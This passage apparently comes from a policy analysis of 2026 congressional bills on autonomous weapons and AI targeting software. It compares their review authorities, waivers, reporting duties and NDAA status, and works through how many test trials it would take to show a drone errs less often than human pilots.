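The directive requires three officials to agree at each stage, and Schiff's proposal would keep the same officials. Coons and Reed would let the under secretary for research and engineering decide alone. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would advise before fielding, and the under secretary for policy would have no vote. This would make it obvious whom to blame for a bad approval, but it would take votes away from the officials with the least stake in new technology.

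Liang describes the Senate committee's text as codifying the existing review process. Most of the criteria in the Coons-Reed version do come from that process, but different people would apply them.

The Coons-Reed bill would require a review before prototyping, earlier than the directive does. Each approval would last three years, and the bill would treat any "substantially similar" version of the weapon as approved. If developers retrained a weapon every month, it would change about 36 times in that period. Schiff instead keeps the directive's five kinds of change that can require a new review, such as different targets or algorithms.

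Coons and Reed also sort autonomous weapons into two levels. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to people if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. The bill calls these levels of "human judgment", although they measure danger. Both levels get the same review, so the classification has no effect on a weapon as the bill is written. It could be useful if Level 2 weapons needed more approvers or tougher tests.

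Kelly would give the decision to the director of operational test and evaluation, who does not build or buy weapons and so has less reason to approve a bad one. Before the director could certify a weapon, a team would have to attack it with jamming, spoofing and other methods. Engineers would have to test it again after any significant software update. There would be no review before development, so the director would see the weapon only after most of the money had been spent. The director's office would also need enough staff, despite the proposed cut to its budget.

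The director must certify that the weapon allows "ultimate human responsibility", which Kelly defines partly as the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the weapon's use of force. No one can do that with a drone beyond radio range, so it should fail. But the definition includes the qualifier "when appropriate given system design", and a manufacturer could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a drone designed to fly out of contact. The director's reading of that phrase would determine whether the bill bans the weapons it singles out or exempts them from its main test.

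Gillibrand is the only sponsor who would make Congress approve individual weapons. If the Army wanted to unlock the drone's automatic mode, both chambers would have to pass a joint resolution naming the drone and its missions. The president would then have to sign it, or Congress would have to override a veto. Requiring these steps avoids the constitutional problem in *INS v. Chadha*. A member would have 30 days to introduce the resolution, and a committee could hold it for 20 more. The Senate could debate it for no more than ten hours. An approval would expire after three years.

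A joint resolution could therefore reach the Senate floor about 50 days after the Pentagon's request, but nobody has to introduce one, and neither chamber has a deadline to vote. Under Gillibrand's bill, the weapon would be stopped if Congress did nothing, whereas at present it would go ahead.

Coons and Reed give Congress a smaller and legally weaker role. The Pentagon could use a weapon without continuous monitoring if the secretary had found it safer than supervised alternatives, told the four defence committees and received no objection from any of them within 30 days. Under *Chadha*, a committee's objection probably cannot block such use, though a 30-day wait without a committee veto would avoid the problem.

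### Software that proposes targets

The House committee's draft addresses the software behind Maven more directly than the directive does. It would require guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Its examples, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, include target development and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He said that planners in the war with Iran used AI to help decide what to attack and with what, and that human planning teams have checks and balances that a program may lack.

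The provision would require the Pentagon to write rules, but they might be weak. The department could mandate senior review of such software, or it could require only a training course.

Gillibrand's more specific proposal would classify AI that recommends targets for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" application and require written approval from an official at the level of an under secretary or the vice chairman. The Pentagon would have to notify the Armed Services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of such software. Because the notice covers categories, Congress might hear about the first program that ranks targets but not about later ones.

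The Coons-Reed bill is contradictory about whether it covers Maven. It requires review of "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which should include Maven. But its exceptions, copied largely from the directive, exclude "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". If software that advises officers is such a system, the exception removes much of what the bill added by including AI capabilities. The introduction to the list of exceptions refers only to categories of autonomous weapons, so an official could also argue that the exception does not apply to Maven.

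For the first five years, the Beyer-Barrett-Jacobs bill would make commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, Axios reports. This would slow down an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds. The check's value depends on the quality of the second source. Press accounts of Minab blamed outdated intelligence, among other things, and an old file could confirm the same mistake even if it was produced without AI. Also requiring the second source to be recent would address that problem.

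Schiff's bill comes closest to addressing the evidence on automation bias. Under the bill, testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Changing "may" to "shall" would make these checks mandatory and produce the evidence on human approval that Congress now lacks.

### What Congress would learn

Kelly's bill would close the widest gap in existing reporting laws. It would require the secretary to summarise the autonomous weapons in development or in the field, including those exempt from senior review. The first report would be due within a year, with later reports every six months until six years after the law took effect. The bill calls only for a summary, so Congress might be wise to require a list.

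Kelly would also create a central record of malfunctions and near misses, modelled on airlines' safety reporting systems. It would include cases in which a weapon chose a target against its commander's intentions, even if nobody fired, so one officer's rejection of a wrong target could help the next officer. Operators could report concerns without fear of punishment, and the defence committees would receive a classified briefing on the record twice a year. The Senate committee adopted the idea of a repository, according to Liang, and Schiff's bill also includes one.

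The Coons and Reed bill would require an annual report until January 2037, seven years after the current reporting requirement expires. It would cover "the administration of this section", but the bill does not specify what the report must contain, so a secretary could comply with a short report on staffing. Gillibrand's certifications would give Congress more information, because each must describe the weapon's missions, target types, limits on use and test results.

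### The case for a statute and the case against

The sponsors argue that the military should adopt AI quickly but under rules it cannot drop when they become inconvenient. Their one-page summary of the bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), calls lethal autonomous systems "genuinely new territory" and says that "speed must be matched with care". *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) also links the bill to a more immediate concern, the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies that insisted on safeguards. A law could settle some of the limits that Anthropic tried to secure by contract, and it would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

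Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the service's former chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force as autonomous weapons become more common. Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were already poor, and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration.

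A statute would prevent the secretary from abolishing the reviews unilaterally. But the Slotkin, Coons and Reed proposals all rely on "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate", so a future secretary could lower the standard without breaking the law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says the Senate draft "essentially bans" lethal force without such judgment. The draft's wording supports that description, but the Pentagon would still decide what level of judgment is appropriate.

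Those who would leave the matter to the executive worry most that legislation will fall behind the technology. Senator Rounds has warned that policy in this area becomes outdated within months, a concern that applies to all of these bills. Bender favours oversight but expects "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" to be difficult as the technology improves. Coons and Reed themselves write that China and Russia are adopting military AI at an accelerating pace and that the United States could lose its advantage if it does not keep up.

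The sponsors have tried to meet this objection. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo on the Coons-Reed bill that describes human oversight and a manual override that would last "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold".

The department's record also weakens the argument that it adapts faster than Congress. The department took more than ten years to define "specific target groups", while Congress has passed a law on autonomous weapons reporting every year since 2023. The greater risk in a statute is a mistake like Schiff's "or", which the Pentagon would have to follow until the next defence act. A short law that set the definition and the duties to review and report would reduce that risk, and the directive could still govern testing methods.

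Civil-society groups have mostly argued that the texts do too little. Liang, writing for the Arms Control Association, points out that the Senate committee's text would ban AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon but not from choosing nuclear targets, while Gillibrand's bill would prohibit both. The committee's text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic bills. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called on Congress to put "robust guardrails" into the 2027 defence act.

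### Where the 2027 defence act stands

The House committee approved its draft by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported. The Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House at first rejected the rule that would have allowed debate on its bill, as an earlier edition of the same report recorded, and did not pass it until 22 July. Senate leaders were still making motions to begin debate on 27 July, LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows.

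On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated by the two chambers. The committee describes it as based on the bill the House passed and the bill the Senate committee reported. This suggests that the full Senate never passed its own version, so senators outside the committee had no chance to amend the autonomous weapons provisions on the floor. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day and had not resolved all their differences. Both chambers still have to pass the same text before the president can sign it.

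It is not yet clear whether the negotiated defense bill keeps the Senate's provisions on autonomous weapons or the House's extension to mission planning. No press report has surfaced on either. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) highlights military pay, ships and the absence of limits on the Iran war. The Senate provisions had an influential supporter in the talks, Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind them and helped to release the negotiated text, but that is not evidence that they survived.

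The opening titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover procurement and research. They include standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Neither provision's heading mentions senior approval. The Senate committee put its provisions on autonomous weapons much later in its draft, among those on AI. If negotiators kept the Senate provisions in the Coons-Reed form, the provisions should appear as a new section 4577 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. If negotiators dropped them, the Pentagon's directive will still determine which weapons need approval, and Congress will have only the reports it already receives.

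## Waivers and the evidence needed to justify them

An official who cannot get a weapon through the required approval in time may be able to ask for a waiver. The 2023 directive offers one, and several of the 2026 proposals would add their own. Slotkin's waiver would require the secretary of defense to certify that the weapon makes mistakes no more often than trained people do. The directive's waiver and Barrett's proposed waiver require no evidence about the weapon.

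### What each waiver sets aside

Under the 2023 directive, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any one of the four reviewing officials asks. An under secretary whose colleagues refuse to approve a drone could therefore apparently still ask for a waiver. The Department of Defense did not define urgent need, set a time limit or require test results.

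The waiver covers only the requirement for senior approval and the list of points that reviewers verify. Most of those points appear elsewhere in the directive as duties of the service that builds the weapon. A weapon that receives a waiver must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, go through realistic testing and pass a legal review, but no senior official has to check that it did. The exception is the design-stage check that the weapon accounts for risks to non-targets, which appears only in the reviewers' list.

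S. 4113, Slotkin's bill in the U.S. Senate, would let the secretary permit lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision, which the directive's waiver does not allow. The secretary would have to make the decision personally, and each waiver would cover one system for up to a year. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, each of which could also last up to a year. The secretary would have to certify to the defence committees that "extraordinary circumstances" require the waiver and that the weapon meets the comparison with people.

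Slotkin's bill would add a waiver but leave the deputy secretary's in place. It requires other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2023 directive, which allows the deputy secretary to waive senior review. An official who wanted to skip that review for a supervised weapon could therefore use the directive's waiver and avoid the error-rate test.

Barrett offered a simpler version in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would let the secretary waive a ban on using offensive lethal force without appropriate human judgment if an "imminent threat" to national security required it. The amendment does not forbid delegation. The secretary would have to tell Congress within five days and report the waiver's duration and any safeguards, but the waiver could be indefinite and have no safeguards. The directive's own requirement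 of human judgment would still apply until the department changed it.

The bill that Coons and Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate has two exceptions of this kind. One would let the under secretary for research and engineering waive the updated legal review before fielding. Nobody can waive that review under the directive. The bill allows the waiver "for longer than one year", which is probably a slip for "no longer than". The other is the exception for weapons that nobody continuously monitors.

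| Waiver or exception | Who decides | Condition | What it sets aside | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive | Deputy secretary | Urgent military need | Senior review | None |
| Slotkin | Secretary, personally | Extraordinary circumstances, and no more errors than trained people make | Ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision | One year, renewable |
| Barrett | Secretary | Imminent threat to national security | Ban on offensive lethal force without appropriate human judgment | None |
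| Coons and Reed: legal review | Under secretary for research and engineering | Real-world conflict or compelling national interest | Updated legal review before fielding | Unclear |
| Coons and Reed: unmonitored weapons | Secretary, if no defence committee objects | Safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives | Monitoring and the bill's other general duties | None |

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft on Bill Sponsor removed both Coons-Reed exceptions from their original places. It replaced the second with an exemption for weapons that steer themselves to a target a person has individually designated, provided the software does not have to choose among potential targets.

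Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee's text does not directly address the deputy secretary's waiver. A directive cannot override a statute, so the waiver might no longer excuse a weapon from a review that the law required. The text would also let "a designee of the Secretary of Defense" conduct the review instead of the under secretary, so a secretary who wanted quick approval could pick someone likely to give it. The House committee's draft would give the department a year to update the directive, where any waiver would presumably remain.

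### A waiver to develop a weapon that nobody has fired

Slotkin's ban applies to the "employment of lethal force". Developing a drone or issuing it to a brigade uses no force, so neither step needs a waiver if the ban covers only use. Yet her bill requires the secretary to notify Congress within five days of issuing a waiver for "formal development" or "fielding".

The drafters probably borrowed the two stages from the directive, along with its list of five kinds of change that require a weapon to be reviewed again. They may have wanted the secretary to obtain a waiver before developing any weapon meant for a prohibited use. Another explanation is that the waiver, which covers "prohibitions" in the plural, might extend to the requirement that other uses of AI be consistent with the directive. A development waiver would then exempt the weapon from the senior review that normally comes at that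 stage.

Because of this mismatch, the five-day notice would not clearly apply if the secretary issued a waiver only for the use of a weapon already in service. The committees would still receive the certification, but perhaps not the detailed account of safeguards, training and test results that must accompany a notice.

The bill's evidence requirement is a bigger problem. Every notice must include results from realistic operational testing, but before formal development engineers have at most a prototype, so nobody can measure how often the finished weapon errs. A one-year waiver would also expire before most programmes had anything to field. The bill would work better if it required a test plan before development, test results before fielding, and notice of every waiver at any stage.

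### How many trials the comparison takes

Suppose testers show the tank-hunting drone a series of vehicles and record each one that it wrongly attacks. If its true error rate is 1 per cent, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without an error is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at 299 trials. Testers who see no errors in 299 trials can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, they would need 2,995 trials without an error.

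A drone that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, it has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Testers can design the test to allow one error, but then they need 473 trials.

Slotkin's condition is harder to test because testers must measure people as well. Suppose the drone's true error rate is 1 per cent and that of trained pilots is 2 per cent. Detecting the drone's advantage with a one-sided test takes roughly 1,800 trials of each, if testers accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring the drone better when it is only as good as the pilots and a 20 per cent risk of missing its real advantage.

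| What the testers want to show | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate below 1 per cent, with no errors | 299 |
| Error rate below 1 per cent, with one error | 473 |
| Error rate below 0.1 per cent, with no errors | 2,995 |
| A drone that errs 1 per cent of the time beats people who err 2 per cent of the time | About 1,800 each |
| A drone that errs 0.1 per cent of the time beats people who err 0.2 per cent of the time | About 18,500 each |

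These numbers are based on the assumptions that every trial is independent and has the same chance of error, that the testers fix the number of trials in advance, and that the software does not change during testing. Two further assumptions are that everyone agrees on what counts as an error and that the trials resemble real missions.

Thirty passes over the same field on the same afternoon share the same light, weather and vehicles, so they are not fully independent trials. If testers run 300 trials in ten such sessions, and results within a session have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. Even if the system makes no errors, that is only enough to rule out an error rate above about 4 per cent.

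The bill requires that the drone's error rate "not exceed" that of human pilots, so a drone exactly as good as the pilots should pass. But a test designed to detect superiority would reject that drone 95 per cent of the time, however many trials it included. Testers would have to choose how much worse than the pilots a drone could be and still pass. If they allowed one percentage point, and both the drone and the pilots truly erred 2 per cent of the time, they would need about 2,400 trials of each.

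Slotkin's bill sets neither a margin nor a confidence level. An official could run 20 trials, see no errors, note that pilots have a documented error rate of 2 per cent and tell the secretary that the drone qualifies. A drone with a true error rate of 5 per cent would make no errors in 20 trials 36 per cent of the time. Congress could prevent this by requiring the certification to state the number of trials and errors and the confidence level.

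A serious test can be done in weeks or months. At 20 trials a day, 299 trials take 15 days and 1,800 take 90. Most trials need not destroy anything, because an aircraft can carry the drone's seeker over a range while testers record what the drone would have attacked. But these trials do not test the last seconds of a real attack, and testers still have to find the pilots for the comparison.

### Why evidence from the field is harder to get

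An enemy will try to raise the drone's error rate. If the drone recognises tanks by their heat, the enemy can cover its tanks and put heaters under plywood copies. The directive requires tests against adversaries who adapt, but testers can try only the tricks they know or can imagine, so an error rate of 1 per cent against last year's decoys may soon rise when the enemy uses new ones.

The most serious errors may also be too rare to measure. Suppose a civilian vehicle that resembles a target appears in one mission out of 200. A thousand missions would produce about five such encounters. The Army would need almost 60,000 missions to collect the 299 encounters required to show an error rate below 1 per cent in these cases. Testers can stage the encounters instead, by driving tractors and school buses across a range, but the staged vehicles may not include the one that the drone would mistake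 for a target in a war.

After each software update, the old test results may no longer apply. Repeating all 299 trials after every weekly update would take more than 15,000 trials a year. The directive instead calls for using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible and identifying any new "operating states", meaning new conditions the system can be in. The test director can then order extra tests of those states or a new test of the whole weapon. This is sensible, but a simulation cannot show how the drone behaves in conditions it leaves out, such as a certain kind of fog.

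GAO has recommended changes to the Pentagon's testing policy that apply to weapons generally but would help with updates. It wants testers to help plan purchases from the start and programmes to test repeatedly with continuing input from users. It also recommends "digital twins", virtual copies of a weapon that engineers can test alongside the real one. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

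Slotkin's standard, a result "inconsistent with commander intent", can be disputed after an attack. At Minab, commanders presumably did not intend to hit a school, but someone could argue that the strike hit the location they had ordered. The directive's definition of an unintended engagement is clearer because it covers force against people or objects that nobody meant to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Testers could avoid some disputes by having the commander write down the intended targets before each trial.

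The standard also counts every error equally. A drone that holds fire when identification is uncertain may fail to destroy a tank the commander wanted destroyed, and that counts as a result inconsistent with the commander's intent. It could therefore make more errors than a drone that fires indiscriminately, even if it kills fewer civilians. A fair comparison would report wrongful attacks separately from failures to attack intended targets.

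An error rate does not account for the number of attacks. A brigade whose pilots make 500 attacks with a 2 per cent error rate will make about 10 mistakes. If drones with a 1 per cent error rate let the same brigade make 5,000 attacks, it will make about 50 mistakes.

The human error rate may be the hardest figure to find. In the aircraft-recognition experiment, West Point cadets misidentified 23 per cent of the practice aircraft. The Patriot's friendly-fire losses in 2003 were about 0.005 per cent of sorties. Neither is a proper baseline for the tank-hunting drone, since the first comes from a picture test and the second counts flights rather than decisions to fire. But a secretary free to choose between such figures could justify approving or rejecting almost any weapon.

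The bill requires a comparison with people "performing equivalent functions under equivalent conditions", but there may be no such people for a drone that works beyond radio range, because a remote pilot can't see through its camera after the link fails. Officials could compare the drone with pilots whose links work, which would be a demanding standard but fair to people on the ground. If they instead counted a pilot without a link as failing every time, any drone would pass.

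### The office that would check the numbers

Slotkin's bill does not specify who must verify the error rate. The natural choice is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but on 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The authorised civilian posts that GAO lists by area fell from a total of 89 in May 2025 to 30 that June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) also cites GAO but gives the earlier total as 126, perhaps because that figure includes administrative staff. The higher figure is consistent with Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which reports the loss of nearly 100 posts. By either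 count, the office lost most of its civilian posts.

The office also removed many weapons from its oversight list, which shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Based on GAO's list of posts, the office had about one civilian post for every three programmes before the cuts and one for every four in January 2026. The change in this ratio understates the loss, because the office shortened the list partly by giving up oversight, and the remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover unfamiliar kinds of weapons. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

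The office's budget and outside support also shrank. Warren's office says the 2025 reorganisation cut the budget by almost 80 per cent, and Liang reports that the department's latest request would cut it by two-thirds. In 2025 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a think tank that does much of the office's technical analysis, received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office, according to CBS News. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months.

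Military Times reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its work on fast-track programmes, although few of them are on its list. Some of its staff worry that the services could use the fast track to avoid certain tests. A waiver request for an autonomous drone bought that way might reach the secretary without any independent test results.

The Senate committee's draft would give this smaller office more work. The director or a designee would have to ensure that every covered autonomous weapon and AI system works in realistic conditions, whether or not it is on the oversight list. Allowing a designee would spread the work, but it could let a service judge its own weapon. In June 2026 the office was still studying how many people it needed, in response to questions from Congress.

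### Fast waivers in war

Suppose an enemy starts jamming every radio link along a front. The Army has a drone that can find tanks by itself and has completed 100 independent trials without an error. Those trials rule out an error rate above about 3 per cent. A full comparison with pilots could take another three months, during which the Army's remotely piloted drones would be nearly useless and soldiers might die. Using the new drone now could be the right decision over empty ground far from any town.

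Slotkin's condition could block that decision, or tempt the secretary to certify something nobody had shown to be true. A new weapon has the least evidence behind it when the need is most urgent. The directive and Barrett's amendment avoid this problem, but they do not require anyone to finish the tests afterwards.

Emergencies can also last for years. A secretary could describe every year of a long war as extraordinary, and a deputy secretary never has to renew a waiver. If a waiver takes a week and a senior review takes months, officials who run programmes will prefer the waiver. Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, includes the line "speed wins". These incentives could make waivers routine, although there is no public record of one under the directive.

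Accuracy may be the wrong condition for a waiver. Senator Slotkin's office argues in its summary of the proposed *AI Guardrails Act* that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", because people must be accountable for lethal force. A low error rate does not make anyone accountable, so if accountability is the reason for the ban, a waiver should also name the commander who will answer for the weapon's attacks.

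Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress keep some power to waive the rules, so that they do not become too rigid, and let any detailed statute expire after a year or two unless renewed. An expiry date would make Congress review how officials had used the waivers, but the restrictions could also lapse if Congress failed to act.

Shorter waivers would address the problem more directly. The secretary could grant a first 90-day waiver for a fixed number of drones in a defined area after 299 trials without an error. Renewal would require the larger comparison with human pilots and a written opinion from the test director. At 20 trials a day, testers could finish 1,800 trials of the drone as the first waiver ran out. They would also need to test the pilots during that time, and an office with 45 civilian posts might struggle to supervise both.
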